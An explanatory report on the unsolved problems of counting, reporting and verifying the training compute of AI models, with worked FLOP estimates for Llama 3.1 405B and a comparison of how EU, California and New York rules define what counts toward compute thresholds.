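# Measuring, reporting and verifying AI training compute: the unsolved technical problems

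## Why training compute is counted and what remains unsolved

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws and several proposed international agreements apply duties or limits to models whose training compute exceeds a stated amount. To apply such a rule, someone must count the operations, report the count and check it. Researchers do not yet know how to do all of this reliably, especially when the developer wants to hide the result.

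Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed and relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week, or 604,800 seconds, one A100 at peak speed performs 312 × 10¹² × 604,800, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real workloads run below peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chip performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a week.

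Training is the stage in which a developer exposes a model to large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. The two can take place on the same chips in the same building, which makes it harder for outsiders to check which one is happening. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a limit applies. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

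### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators would like to know before a model is released, and preferably before it is trained, whether it needs scrutiny. Before training there is no model to test, but compute is one of the few quantities already available. Heim and Koessler point out that a run occupying tens of thousands of chips needs a budget, so the developer has good reason to estimate the compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. Compute also tracks cost. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour, which they acknowledge is optimistic, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million in computing and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer that used less compute to escape the rule would get a weaker model unless it also improved its methods.

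Training compute is also counted because it depends on physical hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case most fully. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but not chips. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which an outsider might notice. A government or a seller can also withhold chips. Very few firms design and make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Records of who holds the chips could therefore begin with a handful of companies.

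Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems too optimistic. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute. They do not think the details are critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. That argument is reasonable for runs far above a threshold, but an error of that size could put a run close to the threshold on the wrong side of it.

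Verification is further from being solved than measurement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, concludes that the technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) observes that compute governance often assumes large, detectable clusters, and that advances in distributed training (training one model across several separate data centres) could let developers do without such clusters.

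Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, so Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as an initial filter that triggers closer examination.

### The chain of tasks

A rule on training compute depends on five tasks: measuring the computation, reporting it, finding the chips, checking what they did, and acting when the report and the checks disagree. An operator and a verifier carry out most of these tasks. The operator runs the data centre and makes claims about how it is used. The verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks those claims.

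Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. For declared computation, the verifier must confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they have any properties the rule requires. To rule out undeclared computation, the verifier must confirm that the declared work accounts for the use of every known data centre, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. These checks take place after operators declare their computation and before enforcement.

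A hypothetical training run shows why each task matters. Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A firm trains a model for 150 days on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster performs 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. There are about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds in 150 days, so the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the firm must declare the run.

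If the firm's engineers estimate utilisation at 30 per cent instead of 40, their total is 9.7 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, and the firm files nothing, in good faith. Even if they count correctly, the regulator never receives the figure if the firm rents its chips from a cloud company and each company thinks the other is responsible for filing.

Now suppose that the firm deliberately does not report the run, and that the regulator knows about only 15,000 of the 25,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 15,000 could have done 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 150 days. This is below the threshold, so the regulator has no reason to investigate. If the regulator knows about all 25,000, the firm can claim that they spent the 150 days on inference for customers. The number of chips and the length of time are consistent with that claim, so a verifier who cannot tell training from inference cannot refute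 it.

The last failure is in deciding how to respond to a gap between declared and estimated computation. Suppose the firm declares 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of permitted work at the site, and the verifier estimates that the site could have done 1.3 × 10²⁶. The unexplained capacity, meaning the share of possible computation that the declaration doesn't account for, is about 31 per cent. It could be an undeclared training run, but if the chips ran at 28 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for all the computation. Unless someone has settled in advance how large a gap prompts an inspection and who has to explain it, the regulator has no rule for acting on the estimate.

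Strength at one verification task does not make up for weakness at another. Baker and colleagues reason that a party trying to avoid detection will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole regime is only as likely to detect a violation as it is at that subgoal. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time, the regime would catch a party that knows these odds 20% of the time. Even this estimate may be too high because, as they note, the calculation leaves out a party that commits several small violations that add up.

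### The catalogue of open problems

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024; journal version 2025) catalogues the unsolved problems, with 101 example research questions. It covers data, models and deployment as well as compute. The compute entries, together with one on writing requirements, correspond fairly well to the chain of tasks.

Before anyone measures anything, someone has to turn a goal such as public safety into a requirement that a firm can meet. In their catalogue, Reuel and colleagues ask which properties of an AI system indicate risk reliably enough to regulate by, and how to standardise technical requirements when nobody can fully explain why models behave as they do. They also find it unclear whether the compute total should include auxiliary work, since modern systems are produced through several rounds of data preparation and training.

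The entry on chip and cluster specifications concerns which hardware a rule should cover. This requires distinguishing chips suited to AI from those used for scientific computing or games, perhaps by their speed, memory or connections to other chips. A poorly drawn rule can miss capable chips. Nvidia's A800, for example, complied with the US export controls of October 2022 but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it was a top seller in China until the US revised the controls a year later. The entry also covers distributed training, including how efficiently a developer could train on many small clusters and how anyone would notice.

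One unsolved problem is how a verifier can locate a chip even when satellite-positioning signals are faked. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, there was no way to know where an AI chip was or who owned it after export. They also ask for chip identities that are hard to forge, because a register of chips would have little value without them.

Two entries in the catalogue deal with how chips are used. Workload classification means inferring from outside signals, such as the pattern of processor activity, whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. The verifier would have to do this while protecting customers' privacy, even though customers may disguise their work and hardware and software keep changing. Workload verification is more ambitious because it means confirming a specific claim about what the chips computed. One candidate is the trusted execution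 environment, a protected area of a chip that can produce attestations, which are signed statements about what the chip is or what it ran. Researchers do not know whether these environments can robustly verify a chip's identity and the data it processes, what could replace them on chips that lack them, or how to reduce the extra computation enough for large clusters. The catalogue also lists the problem of designing them so that they do not enable unnecessarily broad surveillance.

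Any method that relies on the chip itself assumes that the owner has not altered it, so tamper resistance is one of the listed problems. A sealed enclosure would show or resist interference, but AI chips need heavy cooling and fast connections to neighbouring chips, and both have to pass through the seal. It is unclear how secure existing seals are, whether engineers can reconcile them with the performance buyers expect, and whether a chip could disable itself when someone opens it. It is also unclear how secure the trusted execution environments on today's AI chips are. Independent testers had examined them little, though they had already found many weaknesses in the equivalent feature on ordinary processors.

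Usage restrictions go beyond verifying how chips are used. Hardware might prevent high-end chips from training very large models while leaving other uses alone, or a government might permit exports of chips that work only under agreed conditions. Reuel and colleagues report considerable disagreement over whether such restrictions are viable.

None of the catalogue's compute questions covers how large a discrepancy has to be before a verifier acts on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the response to a violation for future research.

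Reuel and colleagues call the catalogue incomplete and many of its tools hypothetical and speculative, and they do not claim that solutions are feasible. An entry is evidence only that some governance proposal needs the tool. Work on several entries has continued. FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems, with sessions on recomputation (repeating a sample of declared work and comparing the results) and on physical sensors.

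### Three settings

How good a method has to be depends on how hard the party being checked might try to defeat it. The research covers a cooperative firm, a firm that may cheat, and a state determined to conceal its training compute. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly divides the contexts for chip security into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial.

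A cooperative firm wants to comply, so its unauthorised training consists of runs it failed to declare by mistake or because the rule was unclear. The engineers who put utilisation at 30 per cent are an example. Clear counting rules and an occasional audit are most of what the verifier needs here, and it can generally trust the firm's own logs.

When a firm may cheat, unauthorised training means a run that the firm knows it must declare, or knows is illegal, and that it hides, understates or passes off as other work. CNAS notes that an "adversary" in the security sense may simply be a company evading regulation. The verifier can no longer trust logs without checking them, but it still has legal authority and can often ask third parties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify an authority before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent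 out computing power verify the notification before granting access. This would catch a firm that rents computing power more easily than one with its own data centres.

When a state is determined to conceal AI training, unauthorised training means training that the state conducts or shields in breach of an international agreement. Wasil and colleagues give two examples, a run that exceeds an agreed FLOP limit and one that lacks a required licence. They treat an unauthorised data centre as a separate violation, which a state could commit before training anything. Because the verifier has no police powers on the state's territory, Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods by how much cooperation each needs. Satellite images and financial intelligence need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, inspections need its consent, and chip-based reporting needs agreements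 that include the hardware makers.

Chips that would satisfy a domestic regulator may not satisfy a rival power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists what would have to improve: hardware that detects tampering, joint audits to rule out back doors, and a supply chain secure enough that nobody can manipulate chips before installation. Experts have no consensus on how hard this kind of hardware would be to develop, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

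Verification may not need perfect security, however. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a state that cheats on an agreement wants to stay undetected. It borrows the concept of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, meaning one that the prospect of exposure can deter. Roughly, a state has no incentive to cheat when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the gain from cheating. If a secret run is worth 10 to a state and exposure would lose it 50, any detection probability above 20 per cent is enough. These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the state values the run at 45, the probability must be above 90 per cent, and a state that expects a decisive advantage from the run may not be deterrable at all.

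## Counting the operations in a training run

An analyst can count the operations in a training run in two ways. The model method calculates the operations the training required from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The hardware method calculates the operations the chips performed from the chips used and the hours they ran. Meta published the figures needed for both when it released Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, in July 2024. The model method gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the hardware method gives about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at peak speed. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore cover the run under the hardware method but not under the model method.

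### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model calculates its output, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much. For each layer of the model it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six:

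training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Updating the parameters adds little to the total, because developers usually process a large batch of text between updates. The token count includes repeats, so text the model processes twice counts twice.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's stated figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

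Even this simple count depends on a convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some authors and software tools count the pair as one operation, which halves their totals. Epoch AI counts the pair as two because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the model (the "experts"), leaving most parameters unused. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of a dozen models, follows this convention. Take a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and 15 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Using the total by mistake would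 give 5.4 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold.

The simple formula also needs a correction for long contexts, because it leaves out some of the operations in the part of the model called attention. There, the model compares each token with the others in its context, which is the text it can take into account at once. The longer the context, the more operations these comparisons take. NVIDIA publishes a fuller formula for Llama 3.1 405B, in which the comparisons take 12 × layers × width × context length FLOP per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. With 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 8,192 tokens, that is 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Everything else takes 2.45 × 10¹² FLOP. The total of 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token is about 9 per cent more than six times the number of parameters, and over the whole run it gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

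At the end of training, Meta lengthened the context in six stages to about 131,000 tokens. At that length, the comparisons take more operations than everything else combined, and the true count per token is 2.3 times what the simple formula gives. This had a limited effect on the run's total because Meta used only about 800 billion tokens in the long-context stages. Even if all of those tokens had used the full context and were added to the 15.6 trillion, the total would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. But the simple formula could be wrong by more than a factor of two for a developer that trained mostly on long contexts.

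NVIDIA's formula also counts comparisons that don't affect the result. A language model can use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, and Meta also blocked comparisons between unrelated documents. Software can either skip the blocked comparisons or compute them and discard the answers. If it skips the half that involve later tokens, the excess over the simple formula falls from 9 to about 5 per cent.

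### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often give the first two together as chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, so the run would have taken at least 78 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format in which Meta reports its utilisation. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

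The model method gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies a utilisation of about 34.5 per cent of the 1.10 × 10²⁶ peak total. Meta's paper explains most of the shortfall. While training was under way, the chips ran at 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed, and at 41 per cent in the configuration with 16,384 chips and a context of 8,192 tokens. Training made progress for only a little over 90 per cent of the elapsed time, which lowers the 41 per cent to about 37 per cent. Including the attention comparisons closes the remaining difference by raising the model count to 4.1 × 10²⁵, or about 38 per cent of the peak total. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the card defines the hours only as the total GPU time for training each model, which could include later stages that the 15.6 trillion tokens do not.

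The two methods therefore give fairly similar counts of the operations performed. The nearly threefold difference comes from leaving out utilisation, which a developer could do in good faith. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the hardware method as total chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations, with no term for utilisation. The Forum regards the method as valid, though less precise than a formula, and suggests it for initial assessments. It works well for these because a run that stays below the threshold even at full peak speed needs no better estimate, but it cannot show that a run is above the threshold.

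A 2.9-fold gap weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that the details are not critical. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that gap equals nine months of growth, which is a long time for a model to be misclassified under a legal threshold.

### How large the errors can be

Utilisation is hard to guess from outside. NVIDIA timed the training of the same Llama model on 576 H100 chips and reached 55 per cent utilisation using 16-bit numbers, compared with Meta's 41 per cent. Applying NVIDIA's figure to Meta's chip-hours gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 50 per cent above Meta's own total. Software alone can change utilisation. On 2,304 chips using 8-bit numbers, it was 38.87 per cent in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.01 (DGXC Benchmarking)* and 42.83 per cent in the next release, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, so the chips needed about 9 per cent less time for the same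 operations. Meta also saw training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

Chips also lose time to failures. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. After a failure, the run resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat the work done since. Meta kept the total loss below 10 per cent, but a less experienced operator might lose much more. The model method excludes the lost time, while the hardware method includes it unless the utilisation figure allows for it.

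Developers sometimes repeat calculations deliberately to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. In activation checkpointing, the developer discards some of these results and recalculates them when they are needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the original 6, an increase of a third. Meta avoided this at the 8,192-token context. Otherwise its chips would have performed about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. That seems right for a measure meant to track capability. But a chip that counted its own operations would include them, so an honest declaration that left them out could be a quarter lower than the chip's count.

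Number formats can cause larger errors. A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits, and it calculates faster but less precisely with fewer bits. The H100's peak speed rises from 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers to 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. NVIDIA estimates that 576 chips would need 98 days to train the Llama model on a trillion tokens in 16 bits and 62 days in 8 bits. Both runs perform the same 2.65 × 10²⁴ operations. Utilisation drops from 55 to 44 per cent because the peak speed doubles while the actual speed rises by only 59 per cent. A verifier who saw the 62-day run and assumed 16-bit numbers at 55 per cent utilisation would estimate 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 37 per cent too low.

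The number format matters even more to a verifier who wants an upper limit. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours allow at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 16 bits, but 2.2 × 10²⁶ in 8 bits. Chips with a 4-bit mode that doubled the speed again could perform up to 4.4 × 10²⁶ in the same number of chip-hours. Developers can also mix formats within a run, using more bits for the calculations that need precision, so the verifier would have to know how much of the work used each format.

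The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ. If an 8-bit operation instead counted as half a 16-bit one, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations would count as 6 × 10²⁵ and fall below a 10²⁶ threshold, even if the resulting model were just as capable. Developers often quantise a model, converting its numbers to fewer bits, after training to make inference more efficient. Quantising at that stage does not change the training count.

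Sparsity refers to zeros among a model's numbers. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, and their specification sheets may list a second peak speed that assumes this, typically twice the ordinary one. Epoch AI considers the higher figure relevant only to inference, so an analyst who used it in a training estimate would double the result. The model method's usual formula would also give about twice the operations actually performed if a developer trained with half the parameters fixed at zero and the chips skipped them.

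Dropout sets a random share of the model's intermediate values to zero at each training step, so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. The chips normally multiply by these zeros as they would by any other number. With 10 per cent dropout, a rule that ignored multiplications by zero would give a count roughly a tenth lower in the affected layers than a rule that counted every operation the chips executed. The Forum's guidance covers neither dropout nor sparsity.

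When a cluster mixes chip types, the analyst has to add up the operations performed by each type. Suppose that 10,000 H100s and 10,000 of the older A100s train a model for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The H100s perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the A100s 3.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.35 × 10²⁵. An analyst who assumed that all the chips were H100s would get 2.05 × 10²⁵, and one who assumed that they were all A100s would get 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. The analyst also needs a separate utilisation figure for each type. If the developer gave every chip the same amount of work, the H100s would spend much of their time waiting for the A100s, and their utilisation would fall to about 13 per cent.

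### Estimating runs that developers do not disclose

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure. Its table of third-party estimates, now mainly of historical interest, gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.5. The paper also claims that exact counts are available for open-source models by definition. This is wrong, and the paper's own table includes an open model from the French company Mistral whose training details are undisclosed. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but not the tokens used to train it. Among the three-billion-parameter models in *ÜberWeb*, training compute ranges from 1.8 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, because one developer used a trillion tokens and another used fifteen trillion.

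An outsider who knows only a model's size could estimate how much compute its training used by assuming that the developer balanced parameters and tokens to get the best result from that compute. This would have worked for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta extrapolated from small trial runs to an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens and built a model very close to that. It would badly underestimate the compute for the smaller Llama models, which Meta deliberately trained on far more tokens than this balance suggests.

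Epoch AI has a procedure for estimating training compute when an analyst knows only some of the hardware details. The analyst looks for the chip-hours, the type of chip and the number format. If the developer does not name the chip, the analyst uses the average peak speed of the chips that researchers used that year. If the format is missing, the analyst guesses it from the year and the kind of developer, assuming that a large company has probably paid engineers to use the faster 16-bit format. This guess would be wrong for a run in 8 bits. By default, the analyst assumes utilisation of 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks.

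For Llama 3.1 405B, the default of 30 per cent utilisation gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 13 per cent below the model count. But utilisation in the training runs that Epoch AI cites ranges from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA, so for another run the default could be out by nearly a factor of two. The chip-hours may be uncertain too. If an outsider believes that a company used between 20,000 and 40,000 H100s for 60 to 100 days, at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation in 16 bits, the estimate ranges from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company might have used 8-bit numbers at similar utilisation, the top of the range doubles to 3.4 × 10²⁶. The range then spans a factor of eleven and includes the 10²⁶ threshold.

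Recent compute estimates are easiest to check for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the research institute MIRI, gives estimates for two 2025 models, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI calls these models near-frontier, but both estimates are no more than a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The largest Qwen3 model in *ÜberWeb*'s table comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates are least certain for closed models whose developers publish neither parameter nor token counts, because outsiders have to work from chips and training time. These are also the models most likely to be near a high threshold.

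### What a measurement standard must fix

Two competent people applying a standard must get the same total, or at least totals on the same side of the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators follow the Forum's guidance and use Epoch AI's model method. Every operation would then count equally, except those repeated to save memory, which would not count, and the total would not depend on utilisation. Which stages of development to include is a separate decision.

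However, the Forum also allows any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, and the Llama run shows that this tolerance is not yet well defined. The simple formula gives a total 8 per cent below that of NVIDIA's fuller formula, so it fails. If the blocked attention comparisons with later tokens are not counted, the simple formula is just under 5 per cent too low and passes, at least for the 8,192-token part of the run. A standard therefore needs to define a reference count for measuring the error, including how to treat blocked comparisons, multiplications by zero and steps repeated after a failure. It would also need revising as developers adopt new kinds of model.

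Epoch AI found that profilers, which are tools that count operations as a program runs, can be very inaccurate. They overcount some operations, undercount others, and leave out those that their programmers did not implement. Before relying on profilers, a regulator would have to test them on runs whose totals it already knew.

The standard should also specify how to treat results near the threshold. If a method is accurate to within 10 per cent, a run measured at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could have used more than 10²⁶. The standard could require a report whenever the upper end of the plausible range reaches the threshold, although developers would then report some runs that were below it.

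Finally, a standard could require developers to submit the chip-hours, chip types and number formats along with the model count. The regulator could then calculate the implied utilisation, as in the Llama example, and question an implausible figure. If Meta had declared half its real number of tokens, the implied utilisation would have fallen from 34.5 per cent to 17, which is low for an experienced developer. This check would catch many honest mistakes and some careless false declarations. But a developer could reply that its software had performed badly. The regulator would need an independent measurement of utilisation to refute that, and the counting methods cannot provide one.

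## Deciding which computation belongs in the total

A developer that can count every operation must still decide which operations to include. A large language model first goes through pre-training, a long run on a broad body of text. Post-training follows, and usually includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model's better attempts at a task. The developer may also generate training data, train helper models, run experiments and abandon some of its runs. Existing definitions differ on how much of this work counts, so the same model can be above a threshold under one definition and below it under another.

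### The four definitions

The EU has the broadest definition. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and providers of such models have extra duties. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

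The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to judge whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft suggested 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which came from academic and non-profit researchers, were unrepresentative.

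California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law does not mention synthetic data, distillation or abandoned runs, and since "shall include" does not make the list exhaustive, it is unclear whether they count.

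The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has almost the same definition. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed the cost requirement and the coverage of distilled models.

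The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower rule, which is not legally binding. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which compares the rule with the Commission's draft, describes it as counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. The rule would probably also exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Post-training and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of the disputed items to justify counting, because it changes the model's parameters and can add a lot of capability for the computation it uses. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that if this continues at larger scales, a future model could far exceed the capabilities a threshold was meant to capture while using a fraction of the compute. That is a reason to count post-training, but it also shows a weakness in the total, which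 counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training even if it adds much more capability.

It is harder to say which operations belong to reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The developer then trains it on some or all of them, which takes about 6. If the developer uses every token, generation makes up a quarter of the computation. If the model generates four tokens for each one the developer trains on, generation takes 8 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 57 per cent of the total. California's wording seems to cover both generation and training. The Commission's narrower count might leave out attempts the developer discards.

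Post-training can also continue after release. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after the model is on the market. A model could therefore cross the threshold when customers are already using it.

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. The argument for counting the computation used to generate it is that a developer can improve a model either by training for longer or by using the same chips to make better data. If only training counts, two developers could spend the same computation on equally capable models and report different totals. The difference can be large, since a model with a trillion active parameters performs 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 10 trillion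 tokens.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers count the computation that generated private synthetic data, including data they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. If the developer in the earlier example kept a tenth of its 10 trillion tokens and counted only those, it would report 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generating the data instead of 2 × 10²⁵.

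The main objection to counting the computation used to generate synthetic data is that the data is hard to trace. A firm may use one dataset for several models, or buy data from a supplier that doesn't disclose which model produced it. Text collected from the web also contains an unknown amount of AI output. For this reason the Commission lets providers leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. This is practical, but it means that whether the computation counts depends on whether someone has published the data.

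Some developers would have little synthetic data generation to report. Microsoft AI (2026) used no data generated by language models in pre-training its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and tried to remove AI-generated material from the data it collected. A rule that excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data treats such a developer the same as one that generated trillions of tokens.

### Distillation, failed runs and experiments

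In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may become more capable than its own training compute would suggest, which is the argument for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Suppose training the teacher took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training the student took 5 × 10²⁴. Including the teacher raises the student's total to 1.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times as high.

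But one teacher model can have dozens of students. If the teacher's training compute counted towards each student's total, a model small enough to run on a phone could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP while being far less capable than the teacher. A firm that distils another company's model also may not know the teacher's total.

Regulators have moved away from counting the compute used to train teacher models. *Practical Principles* says the Commission's draft included it, but the final guidelines let providers leave out the training of a parent model. New York also dropped its distillation clause. In the EU, the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data would still count as part of synthetic data generation.

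Leaving out the teacher's training is reasonable if the law covers the teacher separately, but the law may not cover a teacher that the developer never releases. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing it used it to generate data and provide rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, whether or not they release it, while EU duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission takes this to include using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, but it is unclear whether generating training data qualifies.

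The guidelines leave a smaller gap around reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Providers in the EU can exclude the computation used to train reward models. The guidelines do not specify whether the scoring counts, although it happens throughout the run and arguably contributes to the result.

The argument against counting is stronger for abandoned runs and experiments. A developer may run hundreds of small trials to choose a design, and none of those operations changes the final model. The Commission excludes computation that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed attempts at making synthetic data. It also excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Counting these tests would give developers near a threshold a reason to test less.

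Excluding discarded work is harder to justify when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. The other four runs contributed to the result in the same way as the 90 discarded samples in the Commission's example. The guidelines don't specify which rule applies. A standard could classify runs by purpose, counting full-scale runs that were candidates for release and excluding trials meant only to inform a design. The developer would then need records showing why it started each run.

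### Reused and modified models

Developers often build a new model from an older one. The older model's parameters carry over what it learned, so leaving out the compute used to train it would greatly understate the compute needed to produce the new model. The Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train any existing parameters they start from or combine, and SB 53 includes the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model.

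A running total never falls, so an update can make a model a frontier model under California law even if it changes the model less than earlier updates did. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and updates it three times with 10²⁵ FLOP each, the third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and puts the model in that category.

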